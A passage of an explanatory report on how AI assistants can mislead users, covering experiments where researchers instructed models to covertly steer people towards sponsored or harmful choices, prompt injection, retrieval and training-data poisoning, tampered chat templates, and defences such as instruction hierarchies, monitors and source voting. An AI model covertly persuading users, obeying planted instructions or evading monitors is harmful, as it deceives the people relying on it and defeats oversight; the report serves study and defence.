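The best evidence on the later steps comes from experiments in which researchers instruct a model to steer people. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose from a catalogue of 5,495 books, expecting to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and others chatted with an assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

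Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no steering.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
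| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced about 20%. Listing sponsored books first made no significant difference, but adding persuasion to that placement raised the figure by 34.4 percentage points. A company that pays for a place in an assistant's top three may therefore gain little unless the assistant also argues for its product.

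Only 22.3% of participants with the persuasive assistant and 14.6% of those with the covert one reported noticing any steering. Those who did usually named the right books. These shares limit how many victims could report an attack, though the 1% reporting rate in the earlier example was lower than both.

The models rarely invented facts. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had added caveats to the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. This is a correlation, because the study left the tactics to the models, but it suggests that slant and omission can be enough to change what people choose.

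Salvi and colleagues also tested how much participants valued their choice by offering them a dollar instead of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. In the groups with a persuasive assistant, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly a seventh. Those who still kept it had no strong reason to change their minds, since a sponsored book could be as good as any other. A tenant who learned that an alarm's sensor lasted three years instead of ten would have a much stronger reason.

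### Noticing a product but not the advertising

Tang, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan had 179 people use a chatbot for about half an hour on tasks such as writing stories and planning meals (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024). One group got ordinary answers. For the other two groups, the chatbot worked products into its answers, with a "Sponsored" label for one group and no label for the other. Each group was split between GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5.

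Between 67% and 88% of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown an advertising label didn't notice it. Participants who used GPT-4o rated it more credible and helpful when its answers contained unlabelled advertisements than when they contained none. Tang and colleagues suggest that some participants mistook the product mentions for references and sources.

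The study is less informative about what people did next. Across all groups, 21 participants said they would follow a suggestion from the chatbot, but that count includes people who saw no advertisements, and some of the suggestions were only baking tips or a meal plan. The differences in ratings are also uncertain, because each combination of model and advertising had only about 30 people.

Interviews help explain why people can see a manipulative feature without being bothered by it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that mislead or pressure users. The researchers showed 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29 pairs of answers, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily objected to false claims of authority, intrusive questions and apparent commercial bias. They often missed flattery and padding or accepted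 them as normal chatbot behaviour, especially when concentrating on a task. A few recognised a tactic but liked it because it was comforting or convenient.

Manipulation was easier to notice in these interviews than in ordinary use, because the interviewees could compare the manipulative answer with a neutral one and an interviewer was asking about it. The tenant sees only one answer and is thinking about alarms. Shi and colleagues also recorded what people thought of the answers, but not how they would have acted on them.

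### Choices against people's interests and opinions

In the book experiment, taking the assistant's advice did participants no harm, but *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested choices that could be harmful. Its 233 participants considered hypothetical situations, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that didn't exist or one with hidden subscription costs. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an assistant that ran on GPT-4o.

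Participants switched to a harmful purchase in 28.3% of cases with a neutral assistant and 61.4% with one that had a hidden instruction to steer them towards a harmful option. For emotional problems, the shares were 12.8% and 42.3%. Both differences have an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.68, where 0.5 conventionally counts as medium and 0.8 as large. The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for purchases, but those figures would produce an effect size of about 0.54, so the figures above, from the results section, are probably right.

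In Sabour and colleagues' study, 13.2% of the participants who discussed purchases with the manipulative assistant suggested, unprompted, that it might have hidden motives. Another version of the assistant, which was given a list of established psychological tactics, caused about as many harmful switches (59.6%), but 28.9% of participants suspected it. An attacker who uses elaborate persuasion may therefore gain nothing and be more likely to get caught.

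A biased assistant can sway people even when it contradicts their politics. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave each of 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants divided a city's money between four services, discussed their budget with the assistant and then revised it. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by an average of 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. All four changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group.

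The other task was about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than standard marriage. The slanted assistants moved opinions in five of eight comparisons. In the other three, participants either already agreed with the assistant or moved just as far after talking to the neutral version.

About 54% of the people with a slanted assistant said it was biased, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that it influenced them less than it influenced the rest. If it influenced both groups equally, the two probabilities of acting in the formula above are about equal. But 54% is close to what guessing would produce, so some of these people may not have recognised the bias at all. The groups were also small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

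All these experiments measured decisions soon after the conversation. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) report that manipulative wording still affected 120 people a week later, but their study is too weak to rely on. They recruited participants through academic mailing lists and online communities, and combined compliance, trust and emotion into one index without stating how they weighted each. They also don't report how many people followed the manipulative advice.

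Their statistics also contradict one another. The main test result, F(4, 476) = 28.41, implies an effect size (partial eta squared) of

(28.41 × 4) / (28.41 × 4 + 476) ≈ 0.19,

but the paper reports 0.41. It also gives the correlation between the strength of the manipulation and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. How long a manipulated answer keeps influencing someone is still an open question.

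### Instructed models and attacked models

In each experiment with a manipulative assistant, the researchers wrote the assistant's instructions. The experiments therefore resemble an attack by an operator that uses its own product to mislead its users, or by someone who tampers with a system prompt, more than an attack by a stranger who plants a false claim on a web page.

The difference could make the results overstate how much a planted page influences people. Sabour and colleagues gave their assistant each participant's personality test results and at least ten turns in which to use them, whereas a planted page may add only one sentence to an answer. A passing mention probably persuades far fewer people than a conversation does, so the 34-point effect on book choices shouldn't be combined with the share of deep-research reports that named an invented restaurant.

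The results could also understate the effect of false facts. A tenant who is wrongly told that an alarm's sensor lasts ten years has no competing opinion about it, so the assistant doesn't have to persuade them, as it would if it were promoting one novel over another.

The stakes were low in all the studies, where participants chose a free book, an imaginary fitness tracker or the budget of a fictional city. People spending their own money might look for a second opinion, which Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to do. None of the studies measured how people act on an assistant's answer after the assistant has read text planted by an outsider, so the size of the effect in a real attack is unknown.

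### How often people open the sources

A careful user could catch some manipulated answers by opening the links that assistants usually provide. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that six models included at least one link in 85–98% of their answers to news questions when asked for sources. How often a model cited sources did not predict its accuracy.

The best measurement of what people do with such links comes from the Pew Research Center. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of web browsing by 900 American adults. About 18% of their Google searches in March 2025 produced an AI Overview, and people opened one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits to those pages.

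They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was an AI Overview (8% of visits, against 15% without one) and were more likely to stop browsing altogether (26% against 16%). These differences remained after the researchers controlled for question type and individual habits, but the study wasn't an experiment, so it can't show that the overviews caused them. The 1% is probably a little low, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three links and collected the search pages in April, when some links may already have changed.

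People don't check references much more even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. Participants checked references most often with ChatGPT, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers. Twelve students are too few for a precise rate, but checking was also rare in the Michigan experiment, where only seven of 179 participants clicked on any link in the chatbot's answers.

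People's own accounts suggest more checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which just under a third of users said they regularly verified what AI systems told them. Both kinds of figure can be right, because someone who regularly checks answers may still check only a few of them.

### When the cited page is the planted one

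Citations can make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions.

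Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking only meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citation.

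Readers can easily catch a random citation because its address often has nothing to do with the question, but a planted page is harder to catch because it is about the right subject and contains the claim in the answer. Ding and colleagues didn't test planted pages, but a reader who opened one would probably become more confident in the answer.

If the tenant opened the altered review of the Alder 2, they would find the same false claim that the sensor lasts ten years. Only a source the attacker hadn't influenced would reveal the error. Getting more people to click on citations would therefore help them catch invented or irrelevant sources, but it would help much less with planted ones.

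### Do warnings, knowledge or checking help?

In the book experiment, the warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score, from 17.9% to 35.1%, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The reported standard errors give a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about one, so the labels may have helped somewhat. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tested the labels about two weeks after the unlabelled version.

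Labels had a clearer effect on attitudes in the Michigan experiment, where they made participants trust the chatbot less. But such a label works only if the operator knows which content someone has paid for, and an attacker wouldn't disclose a planted claim. Neither experiment tested a general warning that an assistant's sources may be unreliable.

The evidence that knowledge of AI protects people is weak. Fisher and colleagues found that Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less influenced on one type of topic. Two of the budget comparisons pointed the same way but fell short of statistical significance. Participants rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it highly may have differed in other ways. The researchers present the possible protective effect as an idea for further study.

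Experiencing ordinary AI errors doesn't always make people warier either. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false statements by chatbots. Such errors had left trust unchanged for 49% of the users, and reduced it slightly for 20% and significantly for 31%. Some of the last group seem to have learned about the problem from the survey itself.

Checking answers is associated with lower trust, but this doesn't show that checking protects people from being misled. Ding and colleagues let participants decide whether to check, and people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. To test this, an experiment would have to make some people check and prevent others from checking, then compare the two groups' decisions.

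In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 11% of participants said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One participant would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions outside their own knowledge, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. Someone who thinks this way might check an answer about a medical treatment but accept a recommendation for a carbon monoxide alarm without checking it.

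## Which defences reduce the risk, and why is detection hard?

Few users open the sources behind an answer, and those who open a planted page may find the same false claim there. Most of the protection must therefore come from the companies that train models and build assistants. They can check a model's training data, train the model to resist planted instructions, choose and compare the pages it reads, inspect its answers, and show users where those answers came from.

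### Checking data and files before anyone uses the model

Many training datasets are lists of web addresses, and other people control the pages. An attacker may be able to buy one of the listed domains and replace its content. As a basic precaution, Vassilev and colleagues recommend cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from a file's contents. The dataset's publisher releases the codes, and the developer recomputes them after downloading the data. If a code doesn't match, the content has changed.

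A matching hash doesn't show that a page was accurate. A false article about the Alder 2 alarm would pass the check if it was already online when the publisher compiled the list.

Developers can also filter training data, although Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned text in a very large collection may be very difficult. Even a filter that misses some poisoned documents could help. In the experiment with 250 malicious documents, 100 were too few to create the backdoor, so removing 150 of the 250 might have prevented it. But attackers can contribute more documents, and a developer doesn't know how many to expect.

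For downloaded models, it is hard to find a trustworthy original for comparison. A hash can confirm that a compact file is the one a volunteer uploaded, but not that the volunteer left its chat template unchanged. The altered templates that Fogel and colleagues made passed Hugging Face's scans and, in two sets of tests with AI agents, got past every prompt injection defence the researchers tried. Those defences inspect input from users and outside sources, whereas the template itself adds the instruction.

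This gap looks easier to close than most. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million of these compact files, but they contained only 3,130 different templates. The site could review each template once and warn users about new ones. Researchers are also trying to find backdoors in the parameters themselves by studying models' internal workings.

### Training a model to rank instructions

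Once a model is in use, its main protection against planted instructions is its training to trust some sources of instructions more than others. OpenAI's ranking has its own rules at the top and text from tools, such as web search, at the bottom. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that the instructions at rank i allow. Going down the ranks,

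Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have a reply in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Instructions at each rank can narrow the range of replies that higher ranks allow, but the model ignores any instruction that would leave no acceptable reply. For example, if the tenant wants an answer only in English and a web page contains an instruction to answer only in German, no reply can satisfy both, so the model ignores the web page's instruction.

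Researchers at OpenAI trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, on simple tasks that a program could mark, such as keeping a PIN secret. Another model, without safeguards, kept revising its messages to try to make GPT-5-Mini fail. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward when it resisted.

The researchers then hired 127 people to attack the model and offered bounties for successful attacks. Some attacked a version with a monitor, a second copy of the model that checked whether each reply had followed the ranking.

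| Version | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

The training modestly reduced the model's performance. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and its score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Training can also make a model refuse too much. Without the tasks that penalised needless refusals, the helpfulness score was 0.613 instead of 0.773.

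Operators can also add reminders to the context, either by marking retrieved text as untrusted, a method called spotlighting, or by repeating the important instructions after it. Guo and colleagues found that repeating instructions made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After training, the extra measures they tested helped little, and some made the model less robust.

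*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the ranking as brittle in recent tests of commercial models, because a model may give too much weight to a request from a lower rank. A weakness that matters more for misleading answers is that an instruction to recommend the Alder 2 doesn't obviously conflict with the tenant's request for an alarm recommendation, so a reply could satisfy both under the rule above.

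OpenAI's *Model Spec* closes this gap in principle by giving retrieved text no authority by default. If the tenant asks for the best alarm, recommending a poor one conflicts with the request, but the model can detect the conflict only if it has information showing that the alarm is poor.

### What developers' figures measure

Developers have reported rapid progress against prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports safety test results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that no attack had succeeded against its browser agents in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

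Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, finding no successes would only show that the true success rate is probably below about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). They were not a random sample, and an attacker can keep looking for a method that nobody has tested. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

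An attack's success rate also depends on the product around the model. VentureBeat compared figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for an older model, Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

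If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The reported figure is lower, which suggests that some attacks work quickly while others hardly ever work. The success rate for a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

These tests mainly measure hijacked actions. Anthropic reports resistance to prompt injection under "agentic safety", alongside malicious use of agents that write code or operate computers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for a newer Anthropic model, lists prompt injection under the same heading. GPT-5-Mini's score on an internal OpenAI prompt injection test rose from 44% to 100% after the training by Guo and colleagues, but the attacks in that test tried to make an agent take harmful actions, such as sending malicious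 emails.

A model could get a perfect score on such tests and still repeat a false figure from a web page, because the tests check only whether the model obeys planted instructions.

### Why a false claim is harder to catch than an instruction

The sentence "The Alder 2's sensor lasts ten years" contains no instruction for a filter to detect, and it is the kind of information the assistant was looking for.

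Nothing in the sentence shows that it is false, either. If the manufacturer started using a ten-year sensor next spring, the same sentence on the same page would become true. A filter that examines only the page's text must give the same verdict before and after the change, so it would be wrong at one of those times. To be right both times, it needs outside information, either about the alarm, such as the current data sheet, or about the reliability of whoever makes the claim.

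Vassilev and colleagues cite a related result by Tramèr that detecting inputs designed to fool a classifier is as hard as building a classifier that such inputs can't fool. The result doesn't directly cover assistants, but the comparison is useful because a tool that could reliably tell true claims about alarms from false ones could answer the tenant's question itself.

Filters can still help, because planted claims may show signs such as a promotional tone or appearing on many websites in the same week. But honest advertising campaigns also show these signs, so a filter that removed everything promotional would also remove honest manufacturers' data sheets.

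The model's own knowledge is another source of outside information. Astute RAG, a method described in *ShieldRAG* (2026), has the model state what it already knows and then combines this with the retrieved pages, tracking the source of each piece of information. This should help against a page denying that Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize, but it can't help much against a misleading page about an alarm that went on sale after the model's training ended.

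### Three kinds of defence tested at Cornell Tech

A defence can cut the attack success rate to zero by refusing every question, so a test of a defence needs to report how much it reduces accuracy as well as how many attacks it stops. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which proposes a defence against planted text, therefore aims for the lowest attack success rate that keeps accuracy above a minimum the operator chooses.

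Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech, who got deep-research agents to recommend invented restaurants, examined defences that block sources, filter what the agent reads or filter what it writes.

| Defence | What it caught | Cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking eight platforms for user-generated content | All planted text on those platforms, but none elsewhere | 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and a quality score of 4.26 out of 5 instead of 4.30 |
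| Asking a language model to judge each retrieved text | Catch rate not tested | 7–11% more model calls for user-generated pages, or 33–61% more for all pages |
| Removing text that reads unnaturally | Worse than chance | Removes honest comments before planted ones |
| Comparing the report with one made without planted text | No reliable sign of the attack | Needs an unaltered report for comparison |

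In a test of blocking on all 176 questions, the agent Co-STORM did not run extra searches to replace the missing pages. Its reports became slightly shorter (514 words instead of 547) and cited 12.9 sources instead of 14.9. A measure of how much the sources differed from one another fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking makes the reports worse, although they measured only a tiny loss in quality. They argue that their scores reflect the model's writing more than its sources, and so miss the value of first-hand advice from other users. This is plausible, particularly for questions about cancelling a subscription. But no readers compared the reports, so the actual loss in quality is unknown. Blocking also can't stop a false claim on a company's own website or on a forum that isn't on the list.

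The researchers calculated the cost of having a language model screen each page, but not how many planted texts it would find. A smaller program trained for the job would be cheaper to run, but the labelled examples needed to train it don't yet exist. Developers would also have to keep updating it as attackers changed their methods, and it would wrongly remove some honest posts that mention a brand.

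The test of filters for unnatural text used 300 snippets with planted text and 300 of similar length without it. These filters rely on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They work against garbled text, such as the odd strings in Shafran and colleagues' blocker documents, but the planted snippets in this test read more smoothly than what people had written on forums.

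On the three measures, picking the smoother snippet in each pair would identify the planted one 62–68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary filter flags the less smooth snippet, so it would flag the honest one in most pairs.

For the output test, the researchers compared each successfully manipulated report with a report on the same question made without planted text. The average similarity, where 1 means the same meaning, was 0.86–0.89, depending on the agent. Pairs of unaltered reports on the same topic scored only 0.72–0.80. The attack usually changed only a small part of the report.

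This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the unaltered pairs answered different questions. Two unaltered reports on the same question might have been even more alike. A real operator also wouldn't have an unaltered report to compare against, and making one would require knowing which page to leave out.

None of these tests included a direct fact check. Looking up an invented restaurant in a business directory might have exposed it. The same check would confirm that the Alder 2 exists but would not show how long its sensor lasts.

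### Choosing and comparing sources

Operators can also rank pages by the reliability of their source. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes RAGRank, which includes a source's authority when it scores search results. The assistant would then prefer a testing laboratory's website to an anonymous review. However, this can lower the ranking of an honest new manufacturer's website, and a respected website may host comments from strangers. Even when operators exclude unreliable sites, those sites' claims remain available elsewhere, as the Pravda network's stories did.

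An alternative is to read several sources separately and compare what they say. In RobustRAG, a 2024 method by Xiang and colleagues, the model answers the question once for each document, without seeing the others, and the system then combines the answers (*RAGSentinel*, 2026). An instruction planted in one document therefore can't change what the model writes about another.

A simplified version of this method uses a majority vote. Suppose the assistant reads five pages about the Alder 2, and every honest page gives the correct sensor life:

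| Planted pages | Answers of "three years" | Answers of "ten years" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Three years |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Three years |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Ten years |

In general, the correct answer wins if honest pages outnumber planted ones, so 2m + 1 pages in total are enough when m are planted. The Byzantine generals needed at least 3m + 1 because they had to agree with one another, whereas here a single assistant reads every page directly.

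RobustRAG comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows exactly how it works, as long as the number of malicious documents stays within a limit. An operator can't learn from the guarantee whether the real number is within that limit. Voting also works better for short answers, such as "three years", than for a long report, and it needs enough pages that address the question, because if only one page mentions the sensor, there is nothing to compare it with.

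### Why copied claims break the vote

A majority is useful because several sources are less likely to be wrong together than one is to be wrong alone. This requires the sources to be independent. Suppose each of five pages has a 10% chance of giving the false figure, regardless of what the others say. The chance that at least three do so is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. Voting has reduced the risk from 10% to less than 1%.

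Now suppose three of the five pages copied their figure from the same press release, which has a 10% chance of being false. Those three pages form a majority, so the assistant's answer depends only on the press release, and the chance of a wrong answer is 10% again.

The Apollo-9 articles and the Pravda network both repeated claims across many pages. Legitimate websites also repeat claims. For example, when shops copy a manufacturer's description of an alarm, any error in it appears on every shop's page without anyone planning an attack.

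Asking a second assistant may not provide independent evidence either, because both may rely on the same pages. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Co-STORM and STORM had 37 recurring user-generated pages in common. Gemini Deep Research also relied on some pages repeatedly, citing one YouTube video in its answers to 19 questions about cancelling the same internet service.

Some methods try to group copies before counting them. According to *ShieldRAG*, TrustRAG looks for clusters of retrieved documents with very similar content and treats them as potentially poisoned. It also checks how much their wording overlaps to avoid discarding honest documents along with planted ones. But similarity doesn't reliably show where a claim came from, because two laboratories may describe the same test result in similar words, and one company can state the same false claim in many ways.

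*ShieldRAG* runs a second search for evidence about each possible answer. For the tenant, it would look up both "three years" and "ten years" instead of relying on the first five pages. This could find the data sheet that the first search missed, but also more copies of the false claim. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) notes that recent tests have consistently found substantial weaknesses in defences for retrieval systems.

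### What the interface and later repairs can do

Citations and warnings leave the final check to the user. In the book experiment, a warning and labels did not significantly change what people chose.

Specific information might help more than a general warning. If three cited pages repeat the same press release, an interface could show this, so the tenant would know not to count them as three separate opinions. It could also show when a figure comes from the company selling the alarm. In both cases, the operator would have to trace where a claim came from, which is also what makes voting difficult.

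Other measures help after an attack. Search companies can remove offending pages, as Google's spam policy allows, and users can delete planted memories. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* also includes traceback, which traces a bad answer to the document that caused it. This can stop a page from misleading the next user, but only if somebody notices the bad answer.

### When attackers adapt

Vassilev and colleagues write that no current defence fully protects against indirect prompt injection. They advise designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage, for example by giving different models different permissions. The model that reads web pages might then be unable to send emails. Such limits are a good defence against hijacked actions but much less useful against misleading answers, because an assistant needs no special permission to recommend the wrong alarm.

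Defences also have theoretical limits. One result shows that a model used as a detector can't block every forbidden output. Another shows that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour, so training that only makes the behaviour rarer can't rule out an attack. Such a prompt may still be hard to find, so defences can make attacks too difficult for many attackers.

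Defences that look strong in their inventors' first tests have often failed once attackers adapted. Vassilev and colleagues say researchers should try to break their own defences, but that this is difficult and takes time, so many evaluations are less rigorous than they should be. Studies also make different assumptions, which makes their results hard to compare.

Guo and colleagues kept the newly trained GPT-5-Mini fixed and trained another model to attack it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose with training. Adding the monitor slowed this rise considerably, although the same monitor had brought little benefit against fixed attacks. Combining defences can therefore be worthwhile even if each has gaps, provided that they don't all fail in the same cases. A monitor adds no protection when the same false page misleads both models, and Vassilev and colleagues warn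 that a monitoring model may share the weaknesses of the model it monitors.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist some of these attacks. Under Article 15, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained models, and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

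The duty depends on what a system is for. Software that sorts job applications is generally high-risk, so its provider would have to consider applicants who hide instructions in their CVs. An ordinary assistant that recommends carbon monoxide alarms is generally not high-risk. It is unclear how far Article 15 covers a false claim that someone openly publishes on their own website. The claim can change a system's output, but the article's list of attacks doesn't include false material that a system retrieves while answering.

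The Act's 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for those that are part of products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies therefore need to check the Act's current text to find out when the duty applies to them.
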